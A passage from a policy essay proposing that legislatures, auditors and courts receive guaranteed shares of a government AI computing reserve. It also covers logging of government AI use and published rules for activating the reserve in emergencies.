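Forethought proposes that legislatures and courts use more AI themselves, supported by training, custom tools and technical experts on fellowships. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A reserve could add guaranteed computing to these measures. If the legislature and the public auditor each got 100 of the thousand chips, each allocation could supply about four teams of 20 analysts, according to the most demanding of the earlier estimates for Isambard-AI.

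The guarantee has to hold in an emergency. If the executive could recall the legislature's chips along with the researchers', the legislature would lose them just as the executive was using its broadest powers. Privacy matters too, because whoever runs a computer can usually see its users' queries. A separate machine would be safest, but separate racks with their own administrators and encryption keys would be cheaper. In parliamentary systems, the governing party usually controls the legislature too, so the opposition and the auditor would need their own shares.

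Checking a ministry's AI-assisted analysis requires both computing capacity and the files that the ministry gave its model, which the executive may not want to release. The right to see those files probably matters more than the exact number of chips.

Courts are a harder case because judges decide on the evidence and arguments that the parties present. A judge's private research with an AI system could introduce claims that neither side had a chance to answer. A court could more safely use its share to search long filings, or to let an appointed expert rerun the ministry's analysis in front of both sides. If a haulier challenged the rationing order, the expert could change one assumption about fuel stocks and check whether the ministry's conclusion still held. This requires the ministry to keep the exact model, documents and settings it used.

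Forethought recommends logging all government use of AI and treating the logs as federal records, which officials must preserve by law. It also recommends software that flags suspicious activity to congressional committees or a body like the court that oversees secret surveillance, and a larger role for GAO in auditing AI used for national security. For a policy reserve, the log should record each query, who submitted it, which model was used, and any changes to that model. A thousand Blackwell chips at full capacity could write about a terabyte of text a day. Storing that much text is cheap, but no audit office could read it without AI, which is a good reason to give auditors their own chips.

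A model might not write out all the reasoning behind an answer, which weakens Forethought's argument that AI systems should be easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and leave records automatically. Auditors could still see the question and the answer, which would be enough to catch a minister who asked for a list of opposition districts. Such a minister might use a private account instead of the reserve, so the rules would have to cover private accounts too.

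Officials also need room to consider bad options. If they expect every question they ask the AI to become public within a week, they may not ask how their own plan could fail. Auditors could see the logs of these questions immediately, and the public could see them a year or two later, except for secret material.

The government should publish the rules for activating the reserve before anyone needs them. The rules might let the energy minister and the head of the reserve activate it together, require them to tell the legislature within a day, and end the activation after 14 days unless the legislature extends it. Requiring a vote at the start would give legislators more control, but it could use up half of the ministry's week. Notifying the legislature and setting an automatic end date would take almost no time. The main weakness is that legislatures often renew emergencies out of habit,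 so each renewal should require a new public explanation.

All these safeguards take some effort, and Forethought accepts that rules which slow the adoption of AI too much would also do harm. It expects that any large government AI project will probably take shape during a crisis, when officials reach for whatever plan already exists. In the United States, Congress could use the annual defense and intelligence bills to write such a plan into law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, under a Republican president, which gives the new majority a strong reason to want its own chips and logs.
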